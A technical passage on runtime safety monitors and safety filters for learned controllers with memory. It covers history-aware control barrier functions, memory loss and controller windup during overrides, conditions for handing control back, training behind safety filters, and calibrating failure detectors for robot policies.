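A control barrier function limits how quickly a safety margin $h$ may fall, using only the present state. Altunkaya, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *History-Aware Control Barrier Functionals with Nonsingular Fading-Memory Kernels*, add a rule about how the margin has changed. Their example is an aircraft whose angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) must not exceed 26°. The margin $h$ is the angle remaining before that limit. The aircraft must also retain at least 40% of its average past margin $\bar h$, which means keeping

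$$g = h - 0.4\,\bar h$$

at zero or above. In the average, the total weight of margins more than $s$ seconds old is $e^{-(s/3)^2}$. That is 37% at three seconds, 1.8% at six and about 0.01% at nine, so the filter has a short forgetting time of its own. The filter then applies the usual barrier condition to $g$ instead of $h$, which gives $\dot g + c\,g \ge 0$, with $c = 3.83$ per second.

The new rule also protects the original limit. If the margin has never been negative, its average isn't negative either, so keeping the margin at or above 40% of that average keeps it from falling below zero. Altunkaya and colleagues prove this for a wide class of weightings, provided that the filter can always find a permitted command.

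They then brought a simulated aircraft to nearly the same angle and pitch rate by three different routes. In each case its margin was about 3.9°:

| Recent history | Average past margin | Margin required now | Share of control-surface commands allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 9.6° | 3.9° | 8% |
| Neutral | 7.2° | 2.9° | 51% |
| Favourable | 5.4° | 2.2° | 86% |

The adverse history is the one in which the aircraft lost most of its margin recently. A filter without memory can't distinguish the three histories, so to respect the new rule it may allow only what is acceptable after the worst one. The memoryless filter that Altunkaya and colleagues tuned for comparison allowed 7%.

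The main test had 36 cases. In each, the pilot's command was two pulses of 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 or 3.0 g, with two, three or four seconds between them, after one of the three histories. The researchers compared the new filter with the memoryless one and with a barrier based on a three-second moving average, both tuned to obey the two rules on these same cases. All three filters obeyed the rules. The new filter followed the pilot's command more closely than the other two in every case, with an average error 27.2% lower than the memoryless filter's and 7.0% lower than the moving-average filter's.

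They later retuned the comparison filters on 48 cases and flew 27 new manoeuvres. The moving-average filter broke the 40% rule in 17 of them, while the new filter obeyed both rules in all 27. The moving-average filter enforced a different condition in flight, and meeting that condition had satisfied the 40% rule during tuning only by coincidence.

These numbers measure the benefit of memory once the 40% rule is chosen. They don't show that the rule makes an aircraft safer, and the moving-average filter never exceeded 26° in those 17 failures. The simulated aircraft was a linear model with two state variables, so the results don't show how the filter would perform with the non-linear behaviour of a real aircraft near its limit.

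### When the monitor loses its memory

A computer restart or a flipped bit can erase or change what the monitor has stored. Suppose the pump gave a dose two minutes ago and waited one minute ago, so the automaton is in $q_3$ and a reading is due now. If a restart puts the automaton back in $q_0$, the monitor will let the pump wait again and will not report the missed reading.

When a monitor restarts, its usual starting value is often the most permissive one. If the aircraft filter restarts after the adverse history and takes the present margin as its average, it requires a margin of only 1.6° instead of 3.9°. The 26° limit still holds, but the history rule no longer has any effect. Similarly, if a restart returns a risk budget to its full value, the controller can take the same risk twice.

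If the monitor detects that its memory has been lost, it can safely restart a set-valued estimate from every state that fits the present reading. In the vehicle example, the new estimate would give the distance to within 0.5 m but leave the speed unknown, so the monitor would brake. If the vehicle was in the kernel when the memory was lost, braking keeps it there, and the monitor can resume normal operation once the estimate is small enough. Storing a checksum with the estimate lets the monitor detect a corrupted value as well as a missing one.

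For rules about the past, Abate, Stuckey and colleagues (2020), in *Memory-Loss Resilient Controller Design for Temporal Logic Constraints*, remove the automaton from the running system. Their controller stores only the last $n$ physical states and uses them to look up the allowed commands. If it loses all its memory, the present state is still available, so the list is full again after $n - 1$ steps. A wrong entry also drops out after $n$ steps, whereas an error in an automaton's state can persist forever.

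This loses nothing if the last $n$ events always determine the automaton's state. For the pump, two are enough:

| Previous minute | This minute | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| no dose | no dose | $q_0$ |
| no dose | dose | $q_1$ |
| dose | dose | $q_2$ |
| dose | no dose | $q_3$ |

This assumes that the pump has obeyed the rule so far. Abate and colleagues prove that if some fixed number of past events is enough, the monitor never needs more events than the automaton has states. But no fixed number is enough for a rule such as "After a first fault, never exceed 1 m/s", because the fault may have happened at any time in the past. The monitor then needs a latch like the one in the learned networks.

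A designer can also choose a smaller $n$ and accept a more cautious controller. Abate and colleagues tested this with a robot on a 5-by-5 grid with eight headings, which gives 200 states, 64 of them inside obstacles. The robot had to avoid the obstacles and spend two consecutive steps out of every eight refuelling. An automaton for this rule has 16 states, and seven past states are enough to replace it.

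| Past states stored, including the present one | Robot states allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62 |
| 2 | 123 |
| 3 | 134 |

With three stored states, the robot could use all but two of the 136 states outside the obstacles, so storing seven would add very little.

Safety is least certain while the controller recovers from losing its memory, because at first it has only the present state to act on. If that is one of the 62 states that a one-state controller can handle, the robot stays safe throughout. Otherwise it steers back towards states where a longer history will suffice, with no guarantee that it will refuel in time. In a three-minute run on a real robot, Abate and colleagues erased the memory twice, and the robot never broke the rule. This shows that the procedure can work on hardware, but the robot may have been in one of the 62 states both times. A designer who needs a guarantee at every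 moment would have to confine the robot to those states, giving up more than half of the states it could otherwise use.

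## Taking control away and giving it back

A restart or a flipped bit can damage a monitor's memory, but an override can make the primary controller's memory unreliable even when every component works. During an override, the backup controller drives the machine. If the primary controller keeps running, it receives readings that its own commands did not cause, and its training may not have included such a history. Engineers have to decide what happens to its memory during the override and when it may take over again.

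### How a memory fills up during an override

Suppose the vehicle has a speed controller whose memory is a single number:

$$m_{t+1} = 0.95\,m_t + e_t, \qquad u_t = 0.2\,m_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the target speed minus the actual speed in m/s, and $u_t$ is the commanded acceleration in m/s². The memory adds up recent errors and loses 5% of its value at each step.

The vehicle comes up behind slower traffic, and the backup holds it 1 m/s below its target speed for 40 steps, or four seconds. The primary controller proposes more and more acceleration, but none of it reaches the motor, so the error stays at 1. Starting from zero, the memory after $k$ steps is

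$$m_k = 20\,(1 - 0.95^k)$$

After 40 steps, $m$ is about 17.4 and the proposed command is about 3.5 m/s², although the vehicle can only accelerate at 2 m/s².

Now let the target speed drop to the actual speed just as the primary controller regains control. The error is zero, and so is the correct command. But the memory drains by only 5% per step, so the command stays above the vehicle's limit for 11 steps and takes 38 steps to fall below 0.5 m/s². (This calculation holds the error at zero. In practice the vehicle would speed up, and the negative error would drain the memory sooner, but the vehicle would still exceed its target by about 1.9 m/s.)

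The monitor still checks every command, so the surge can't break the safety rule. But it can trigger another override, and the memory may then fill up again.

### Freeze, reset or update

An engineer can freeze the controller's memory during an override, reset it, let it update as if the machine had executed the controller's commands, or update it with the commands the machine actually executed.

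We can compare these on a slope where the vehicle needs a command of 0.5 m/s² to hold its speed. Before the override, the memory has settled at 2.5, which produces that command. The backup again holds the vehicle 1 m/s too slow for 40 steps. The table shows the primary controller's first command after the override, in m/s².

| Memory during the override | Slope continues (0.50 holds the speed) | Road has levelled out (0 holds the speed) |
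|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reset | 0 | 0 |
| Updated as if its own commands had gone out | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Updated with the executed commands | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The last row adds a correction to the memory update:

$$m_{t+1} = 0.95\,m_t + e_t + 4\,(u^{\text{exec}}_t - 0.2\,m_t)$$

When the machine executes the controller's own command, the bracketed term is zero, so there is no correction. During an override, the correction moves the memory towards a value that would have produced the executed command.

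Freezing the controller's memory preserves what it has learned, which is useful if the override is short. Freezing fails when the memory describes something that changes quickly. For example, a controller that computes speed from its last two range readings might be frozen when the reading is 40.0 m. If the vehicle is 20.0 m from the wall when the controller resumes, the controller divides the 20 m difference by one 0.1 s step and computes a speed of 200 m/s.

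A reset removes the surge and returns the memory to a value that tests have probably covered. It also erases what the memory held about the slope, the strength of the brakes, or the bin that the cube came from. The reset value is not always a good place to resume, because the machine may be in the middle of a manoeuvre that no training run started from. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) calls starting from zero naive, and leaves open how a trained policy should set its memory while acting.

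Letting the network update as usual takes no extra engineering and keeps the memory up to date with the readings. But the memory then contains a false record of what caused those readings. For example, an insulin pump's controller may propose doses while the monitor keeps the pump off. If the memory counts those doses as delivered, the controller may give too little insulin afterwards. Similarly, if the vehicle's controller requests braking at 2 m/s² while the backup brakes at 5 m/s², its memory could represent the brakes as two and a half times as strong as they are.

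Feeding in the executed commands corrects this account, provided that the network has an input for them. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, compare several ways to build one. The simplest adds the last command to the memory update, which in the notation used here is

$$h_{t+1} = \sigma(W_y y_t + W_h h_t + W_u u_{t-1} + b)$$

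The engineer only has to make sure that $u_{t-1}$ is the executed command, not the proposed one. Schlegel and colleagues note that some earlier recurrent networks seem to leave the command out. These networks can take only the readings as input, so the engineer cannot include the override.

Even an accurate history may differ from those the network saw in training. If $u_{t-1}$ was always the network's own command during training, the training data never included a value that conflicted with the rest of its memory.

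### Windup and bumpless transfer

Control engineers have known this problem for decades from controllers with an integral term, which adds up past errors much as $m$ does. If an actuator reaches its limit, the error persists and the sum keeps growing, which is called integrator windup. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, simulate a car on cruise control that meets a 6° slope five seconds into the run. The throttle opens fully, and the sum grows until the car is back at its target speed at 25 seconds. By then the sum is so large that the throttle stays fully open, so the car overshoots and does not settle until 40 seconds.

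Their remedy, like the correction above, feeds the difference between the executed and the commanded input back into the integrator. When an operator takes manual control, the same connection makes the integrator follow the operator's commands, so the output does not jump when automatic control resumes. Engineers call this bumpless transfer, and it is standard in industrial equipment. For controllers without an integral term, Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a version that adjusts a constant offset instead.

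Some also favor freezing. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) simulates a heating controller that stays active while the plant is off from 22:00 to 06:00. The error it accumulates during those hours causes it to overheat the room after the restart. The review reports that the preferred remedy is to disable the controller whenever the plant is off. One alternative is to leave out the integral term until the plant has been running for a while.

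*Multivariable Anti-Windup and Bumpless Transfer* (Campo, Morari and Nett, 1989) treated actuator limits and substituted commands in one theory. *A Unified Framework for the Study of Anti-Windup Designs* (1993) showed that all known linear anti-windup schemes were special cases of a single framework. Both assume linear controllers, so their analysis does not carry over directly to a recurrent network.

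A smooth handover can also be the wrong goal. If the backup brakes at 5 m/s² until handover and the speed error is 1 m/s, the correction above leaves the speed controller with a command of about −4.5 m/s², so the vehicle would keep braking after the danger had passed. For controllers that estimate the machine's state, Åström and Murray recommend giving the estimator the actuator's real output instead of the commanded one. This approach suits a learned controller better because it corrects the estimate without forcing the next command to resemble the last one.

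### Rebuilding the memory from a log

Another method from classical control calculates a suitable memory state at the moment of the switch. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) uses one controller to maximise power and another to track a power target. When the turbine switches between them, the incoming controller starts from the state that would have made its past inputs and outputs match the actual ones most closely.

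Such a state could be hard to find directly when the controller is a neural network, but an engineer can approximate it by resetting the network and replaying a log of recent readings and executed commands. The log has to be longer than the forgetting time, and even then replay won't recover a fact that a latch stored before the log began.

Reinforcement learning uses the same procedure, called burn-in, for a related reason. Training programs store old experience and reuse it, sometimes with the memory state the network had at the time. But training changes the weights, and the new network would have produced a different memory state from the same history. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this problem in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) adds that the stored state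 gets less accurate the more the weights change. Burn-in replays the first part of a stored sequence through the current network before learning from the rest.

A frozen memory can go stale in the same way if engineers retrain the network during an override.

### Conditions for handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the primary controller stayed off until someone switched it on again. Returning control automatically requires a stricter test than taking it away, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly.

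The usual test for handing control back is whether the margin is large enough. For the vehicle, the margin is the distance that would remain after full braking. At 5 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² for one second reduces it by 8.4 m, because the vehicle travels 6 m and its stopping distance grows by 2.4 m. If the margin is at least 8.4 m at handback, no sequence of permitted commands can cause another override within the next second, whatever the controller's memory contains.

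A minimum waiting time before giving control back stops noisy readings near the threshold from causing repeated switches. Taking control away must remain immediate.

The third condition is a warm-up. The primary controller runs and the monitor checks its proposals, but the machine still executes the backup's commands. The primary controller regains control after a set number of acceptable proposals in a row. The warm-up should last at least as long as the forgetting time, so that errors from the start of the override have faded. It also has to use the executed commands. With the uncorrected speed controller, a longer warm-up makes the surge worse, because the proposals climb towards 4 m/s² for as long as the error lasts. If the monitor rejects proposals above 2 m/s², the controller fails the check from the 14th step on and never regains control. Acceptable proposals during a warm-up are also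 weaker evidence than the same number of acceptable executed commands, because the proposals don't affect later readings.

Engineers could also phase the primary controller in gradually. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most safety filters make a binary choice between two policies, and develops a smooth combination of them as an alternative. The monitor would have to check the blended command itself, because averaging a swerve to the left of an obstacle with a swerve to the right could steer the vehicle straight into it.

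### The Neural Simplex Architecture

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added automatic handback to Simplex, and they retrain the learned controller while the backup is in charge. At each step of an override:

1. the learned controller proposes a command, which the machine doesn't execute;
2. a simulator predicts the state that this command would have led to;
3. the command receives a large penalty if it would have left the region where the backup can keep the machine safe, and an ordinary performance reward otherwise;
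4. a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the weights, using this example and others from a stored pool.

Phan and colleagues propose two tests for when to return control to the learned controller. One simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control if no override would occur. The other requires the system to be a certain distance from the switching boundary. Phan and colleagues stress that neither choice affects safety, because the monitor keeps checking every command. The distance test suits a controller with memory better, since it doesn't rely on predicting the controller's commands.

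Their simulated rover, which drives at up to 0.8 m/s among 12 obstacles, uses the distance test. At top speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle, and the learned controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

In 10,000 runs, the monitor overrode the controller in 456, for a total of 70,974 steps. That is about 156 steps, or 16 seconds, for each of those runs, much longer than the four-second override in the worked example. Phan and colleagues then tested the controllers without a backup on 1,000 starting positions, ending a run wherever the monitor would have intervened:

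| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Initial training | After about 71,000 retraining updates | After 3 million more steps of initial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override needed | 100 | 8 | 78 |
| Target reached | 865 | 970 | 879 |
| Time ran out | 35 | 22 | 43 |

Retraining clearly worked better than more of the same training, though the comparison slightly overstates its advantage. The rover added examples to the pool at every step, including steps when the learned controller was in charge, so 10,000 runs would have supplied far more than 71,000 new examples. The obstacles were also in the same places during training and testing. The retrained controller still needs its monitor, because 8 runs in 1,000 required an override.

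The second case is an artificial pancreas, which controls blood glucose by delivering insulin. The backup can only turn the pump off, since nothing can remove insulin already given. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the controller. The monitor overrode it in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without a backup, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs and the retrained one in none. Phan and colleagues report 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 overridden runs if every step of an override produces an update.

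Both controllers were memoryless and received the full physical state, which for the pancreas included the insulin under the patient's skin. A real pump can't measure that insulin and would need to remember past doses, so the results don't show that the method works for a controller with memory.

### Training with the filter in place

A controller trained without its monitor may keep proposing commands that the monitor rejects. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reports that this produces "chattering", or repeated switching between the two. The paper's solution is to treat the filter as part of the machine. The policy proposes $a$ in state $s$, the machine executes the filtered command $\phi(s, a)$, and the policy receives the reward for that filtered command.

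The best policy in this filtered setting, run with the same filter, provably performs as well as the best policy that is always safe. A perfect filter leaves safe commands unchanged, so every safe policy is still available. The filter also makes any policy safe, so a filtered policy can't do better than the best safe one.

In two simulated driving tasks, with five training runs each, a filter that simulated its fallback manoeuvre allowed no violations during training, and its final rewards matched or exceeded those of two standard methods. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than either standard method.

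Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum, and replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's. Controllers that learned from the replacement commands later made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 tests, while those that instead received a penalty for such proposals made none. These results don't contradict the previous point, because the tests ended at the first unrecoverable proposal, whereas Oh and colleagues keep the filter in place. Training behind a filter doesn't discourage proposals that the filter corrects without a penalty, so engineers shouldn't remove the filter afterwards.

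The two experiments also differ in which command the learning algorithm uses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward on the executed command, not only on the rejected proposal. *FAITH* (2026), which includes experiments with humanoid robots, adjusts the policy according to the probability of the policy's own proposals but scores them by the reward from the filtered run. The policy can then adapt to interventions without a separate safety penalty.

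For a controller with memory, the training sequences should also continue through the override and past the handback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) instead ends the run with a penalty at an override, and proves that the best policy then never triggers one, provided an acceptable alternative always exists. But training only approximates the best policy, so overrides can still happen, and runs that end there contain no examples of resuming control. *SafeExplorer* (2026) keeps the override steps in the sequence but marks them and excludes them from the policy's ordinary update. A recurrent version could do the same while still passing the marked steps through the memory.

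The theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't yet cover such a controller. It assumes that the policy receives the full physical state and that the filter depends only on the present state and the proposed command. A minimum waiting time violates the second assumption, because whether a command goes through also depends on how long ago the override began. It also blocks some safe commands, which a perfect filter never does. Giving the controller the timer and a signal showing which controller is in charge would remove the hidden dependence on history, but the waiting time would still block some safe commands.

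## Watching inputs and memory for faults and attacks

A controller that has regained control can still fail at its task even if every command it issues is viable. The cube-sorting robot, for instance, can carry its cube safely to the wrong bin. A command check misses this mistake because no limit on speed, force or distance rules it out. The check also intervenes only when the next command would leave the backup controller without a safe way out, and by then the controller's memory may have been wrong for minutes.

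A warning monitor checks for faults and attacks directly by computing a score from the controller's inputs, memory or planned commands. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The robot can then stop, ask a person for help, or hand over to the backup while it still has a safety margin.

The score is only statistical evidence. High scores were associated with failures in past runs, but a run with a low score can still fail, so a warning monitor does not guarantee safety. An alarm can justify a stricter command check or an early handover, but the check must never be relaxed because no alarm was raised.

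Much of the recent research concerns robot arms whose controllers learned from human demonstrations. These studies generally count a run as a failure if the robot doesn't complete its task, even if nothing dangerous happens. They count an alarm as false if the run succeeds.

### Unusual inputs

A detector of unusual inputs can learn from successful runs alone, which helps because failures are costly to collect and too varied to list. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train a network $f$ to carry observations along straight lines to random noise, in which every number has mean 0 and variance 1. At run time the detector takes one step along such a line and measures how far from zero it lands:

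$$Z = O + f(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert Z \rVert^2$$

The observation $O$ contains compressed camera images and the robot's own joint or hand positions. In one simulated task, it has 274 numbers. If the observation is familiar, each number should add about 1 to the score, for a total of about 274, give or take 23. An unfamiliar observation's score may be much further from 274.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that compares the outputs of two networks instead. One network has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The score is the distance between their outputs, which is small on familiar observations and tends to be larger on unfamiliar ones. FIPER adds up the scores over a sliding window because one odd image rarely matters.

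A sequence can also be faulty when every reading in it is ordinary, like the late velocity signals that probably made the quadrotor oscillate. Suppose the vehicle's range finder freezes at 20.0 m while the vehicle travels at a steady 10 m/s. A reading of 20.0 m is normal on its own, so the detector has to compare it with a prediction from earlier readings.

1. One step after the freeze, the distance should be 19.0 m, which is 1.0 m less than the reading. Two readings that are each accurate to ±0.5 m can disagree by that much.
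2. After two steps the distance should be 18.0 m. The difference is now 2.0 m, and sensor error can't explain it.

Slower faults would be hard to detect with Xu and colleagues' score, because it covers only the two latest observation steps. They chose this short window to avoid overfitting, but they list the lack of longer sequences as a limitation.

### Unusual memory states

If the monitor can read the controller's memory state, it can compare that state with those recorded in successful runs. Checking each number separately is not enough. Suppose the memory holds two numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, that nearly always rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). Both numbers are individually ordinary in the states (0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.8), but the second combination hardly ever occurs. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

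$$d = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)}$$

Here $h$ is the memory state, $\mu$ is the average state, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers in the state vary together. The distance is 1.6 for the first state and 7.2 for the second.

Unlike an exit from a verified set of memory states, a large distance may only mean that the robot is doing something unusual but correct.

A detector can do better if it also learns from failures. *SAFE* (2025) uses activations from the last layer of vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and a written instruction into robot commands. In a plot of one model's activations on ten simulated tasks, the activations from failing runs gathered in the same region, whatever the task. In one run, the activations moved into that region after the robot dropped a pot halfway through. SAFE therefore trains a small network to turn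 activations into a failure score.

The usual measure of such a score is the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. On simulated tasks that the detector had not trained on, SAFE reached 78%, compared with 67% for the Mahalanobis distance and 74% for the best distance measure tested.

The models recompute these activations from the current images, instruction and robot state, and carry over little except the rest of the last plan, so the activations are not a memory state. The result makes it plausible that a recurrent controller's activations would also reveal trouble, but it doesn't cover memory that builds up over a long run.

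### Plans and models that disagree

Many robot controllers plan several commands at once, execute the first few and then plan again. The old and new plans overlap, and a large difference between them suggests that the controller keeps changing its plan. If each plan covers $H$ steps and the robot executes $s$ of them before planning again, the two plans share $H - s$ steps. *ActProbe*, a detector by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the mean squared difference between the plans over those shared steps.

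Take a single joint with $H = 4$ and $s = 2$. The robot has executed steps 1 and 2 of the old plan, and there are two possibilities for the new one:

| Commanded joint speed | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan | 0.4 | 0.5 | | |
| New plan, normal run | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| New plan, failing run | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

In the normal run the differences are 0 and 0.1, so the score is $(0 + 0.01)/2 = 0.005$. In the failing run they are 0.6 and 0.8, so the score is $(0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.5$, a hundred times as much.

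ActProbe also measures the size of the new plan, because oversized corrections often precede failure. This size, the square root of the sum of squared commands, is 0.67 in the normal run and 1.14 in the failing one. A small recurrent network turns both measures and the elapsed time into a probability of failure, and the monitor compares the highest probability so far with its threshold.

A robot's plan can also change sharply for a good reason, such as when it commits to passing an obstacle on one side rather than the other. FIPER therefore samples many plans from the same observation and measures their entropy, which depends on how many separate places the plans lead to. If four of eight sampled plans lead to one place and four to another, the entropy is 1 bit. If all eight lead to different places, it is 3 bits. The variance could be just as large in the first case as in the second, even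 though the robot has only two clear options. FIPER adds up the entropy over the steps of the plan and raises an alarm only if both this score and its score for unusual inputs are too high.

None of these scores detects a robot that consistently does the wrong thing. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) handles such failures separately, using a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. This approach offers no formal guarantee of detecting failures.

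Another option is to train several controllers separately and compare their commands. Each controller has its own memory state, and two networks can store the same fact in different ways, so the monitor should compare commands instead of memory states. Every controller also needs to receive the commands that the machine executed. Controllers that learned from the same data may make the same mistake.

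Computing time limits what a monitor can compare. In the tests of *SAFE*, sampling ten plans instead of one slowed two models by factors of 1.5 and 2.2. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a method that samples 256 plans took 1.45 seconds per step, while their own score took at most 0.04 seconds. A vehicle at 10 m/s travels 14.5 m in 1.45 seconds.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold from successful runs without assuming a particular distribution of scores. The basic version works as follows.

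1. Collect $n$ successful runs that played no part in training the detector, and note the highest score in each.
2. Sort these $n$ numbers from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a permitted false-alarm rate $\delta$ and compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use the $k$-th number as the threshold. If $k$ is larger than $n$, there are too few runs for that rate.

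Suppose nine successful runs have highest scores of 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.7. For $\delta = 0.2$, $k$ is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 2.4. If a tenth successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It exceeds 2.4 only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 20%.

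A rate of 10% would require a threshold of 3.7, and a rate of 5% would require at least 19 runs. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each of their two physical tasks. With ten runs, the formula gives no finite threshold for rates below about 9.1%, but nine of the ten rates they used were below this limit.

The bound also holds only on average over the sets of calibration runs an engineer might have collected. Nine runs may all have unusually low scores by chance. With nine runs and $\delta = 0.2$, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 30% for about one set in five.

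Most importantly, the bound covers false alarms and not missed failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it perfectly.

Scores often start low and change during a run, so several detectors vary the threshold at each step. They compute the average score at each step from one group of successful runs. They then use a second group to measure how far a run's score typically strays from that average at its worst moment, and set the threshold to the average plus that amount. The bound still holds because this method treats each run as one unit.

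Setting the threshold separately at each step makes the detector more sensitive, but the bound no longer holds. If 5% of successful runs exceeded the threshold at each step, and the steps were independent, 87% of successful 40-step runs would raise at least one false alarm.

### When the bound no longer holds

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run could equally well have occurred in any other order.

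**Correlated steps.** One stiff joint can raise every score in a run, so the 4,500 scores from nine runs of 500 steps may provide little more information than nine independent calibration examples. A controller with memory can also link one run to the next. The legged robots that keep their context after a fall begin the second attempt in a condition that depends on the first. In that case, it is safest to count the whole period between memory resets as one example, though a robot that works for weeks without a reset provides very few such examples.

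**Changing conditions.** Xu and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds using normal runs, then changed the conditions on two physical tasks. In a towel-folding task, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. Most detectors did worse, and at times they flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs first.

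*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) prepares a SAFE-style detector for such changes by adding runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. This improved detection in the paper's tests, but it covers only the kinds of change the designers thought of. It also doesn't restore exchangeability, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

**Interventions.** If alarms end a run, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. Suppose an engineer sets the alarm threshold to stop 20% of the runs that would succeed, and later recalibrates only on the runs that finished. The new data lacks the highest-scoring fifth of the runs that would have succeeded. With many runs, the new threshold lies at the 64th percentile of the original scores for such runs, so false alarms rise to 36%. Another round raises them to 49%. To avoid this, the engineer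 can let a random share of flagged runs continue under the command check and give those runs extra weight when recalibrating.

A safety filter also changes the data the controller receives. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot arm working near a moving object. Without a filter, the arm completed 91% of its tasks on average. With a control barrier function, which could push the arm off its planned path, it completed 4%. With a filter that only braked along the planned path, it completed 69 to 72%. The researchers attribute much of the difference to states missing from the training data.

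They also left speed out of the controller's inputs so that braking would not look unusual. This may fail for a controller with memory, which can infer speed from successive joint angles. The engineer should therefore collect calibration runs with the command check and the safety filter on.

### How well failure detectors work

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. In simulation, robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place. Physical robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. Many test runs used altered objects or starting positions. The headline result is that FIPER detected 92% of failures, but it also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. Those figures come from a threshold set separately at each step. The results with the two thresholds that have a bound are quite different:

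| Threshold | False-alarm bound | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | yes | 59% | 13% | 45% of maximum run length |
| Changing, set over whole runs | yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Changing, set separately at each step | no | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The permitted false-alarm rates averaged 5.5%, so even the thresholds with a bound raised more than twice as many false alarms as intended. The bound doesn't cover altered conditions, and the researchers used the same runs to train and calibrate the detector. The two physical tasks had only 20 test runs each. The researchers also chose the window length and threshold type that gave the best results across the five tasks, which probably makes all the compared detectors look somewhat better than they would on a new task.

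FIPER measures alarm times from the start of the run, so they don't show how long before the failure an alarm comes. In the chair task, the maximum length is 22 steps, but the average run lasts only 8. FIPER's alarms there come on average at 27% of the maximum, or about step 6. For a handover, an engineer needs to know how many seconds remain before the failure becomes unavoidable. *SAFE* comes closer to this by marking by hand when each failure happened or when a person should have stepped in, and finds that some alarms may come before that moment.

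Xu and colleagues tested their approach on four simulated tasks and two physical ones, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They report an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. The reported averages seem to use the best score for each setting, so a single score chosen in advance would probably do worse. When Römer and colleagues reimplemented the noise-based score for their own five tasks, it detected 55% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs.

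Early detection is harder. Huang and colleagues compared detectors using only the first quarter of each run. On unfamiliar tasks, the simpler version of SAFE had an average ROC-AUC of 65% and ActProbe had 74%. The researchers suggest that a model's activations mix the scene's appearance with the robot's behaviour, so a small detector learns details of its training tasks. Activations still have some advantages, as a version of SAFE scored 75% on one set of familiar tasks, while ActProbe scored 70%.

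The physical-robot results of Rajaprakash and colleagues are less encouraging. They are reported as F1 scores, which combine the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one controller, the SAFE detector scored 0.41 and the improved version 0.54. Raising an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the runs failed. With a second controller, the improved detector scored 0.81, while constant alarms would have scored 0.77. The detectors' scores are averages over nine alarm settings. A well-chosen setting could do better, but an engineer would have to choose it without seeing the test results.

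The detectors also differ in how much access they need to the controller:

| Detector | What it reads | Learns from failed runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, main score | output of the controller's image encoder, robot's joint or hand positions | no |
| *SAFE* | internal activations in the last layer | yes |
| Römer and colleagues | output of the controller's image encoder, sampled plans | no |
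| Huang and colleagues | planned commands, task description | yes |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues | internal activations near the output | yes |

ActProbe needs the least access and would work with a controller whose internals are secret. The controllers in these studies plan from the latest observation or a short window, so the results are weak evidence about faults that stay in memory for minutes or hours. (Measuring a monitor's errors over whole missions is a separate task.)

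### Attacks that act through memory

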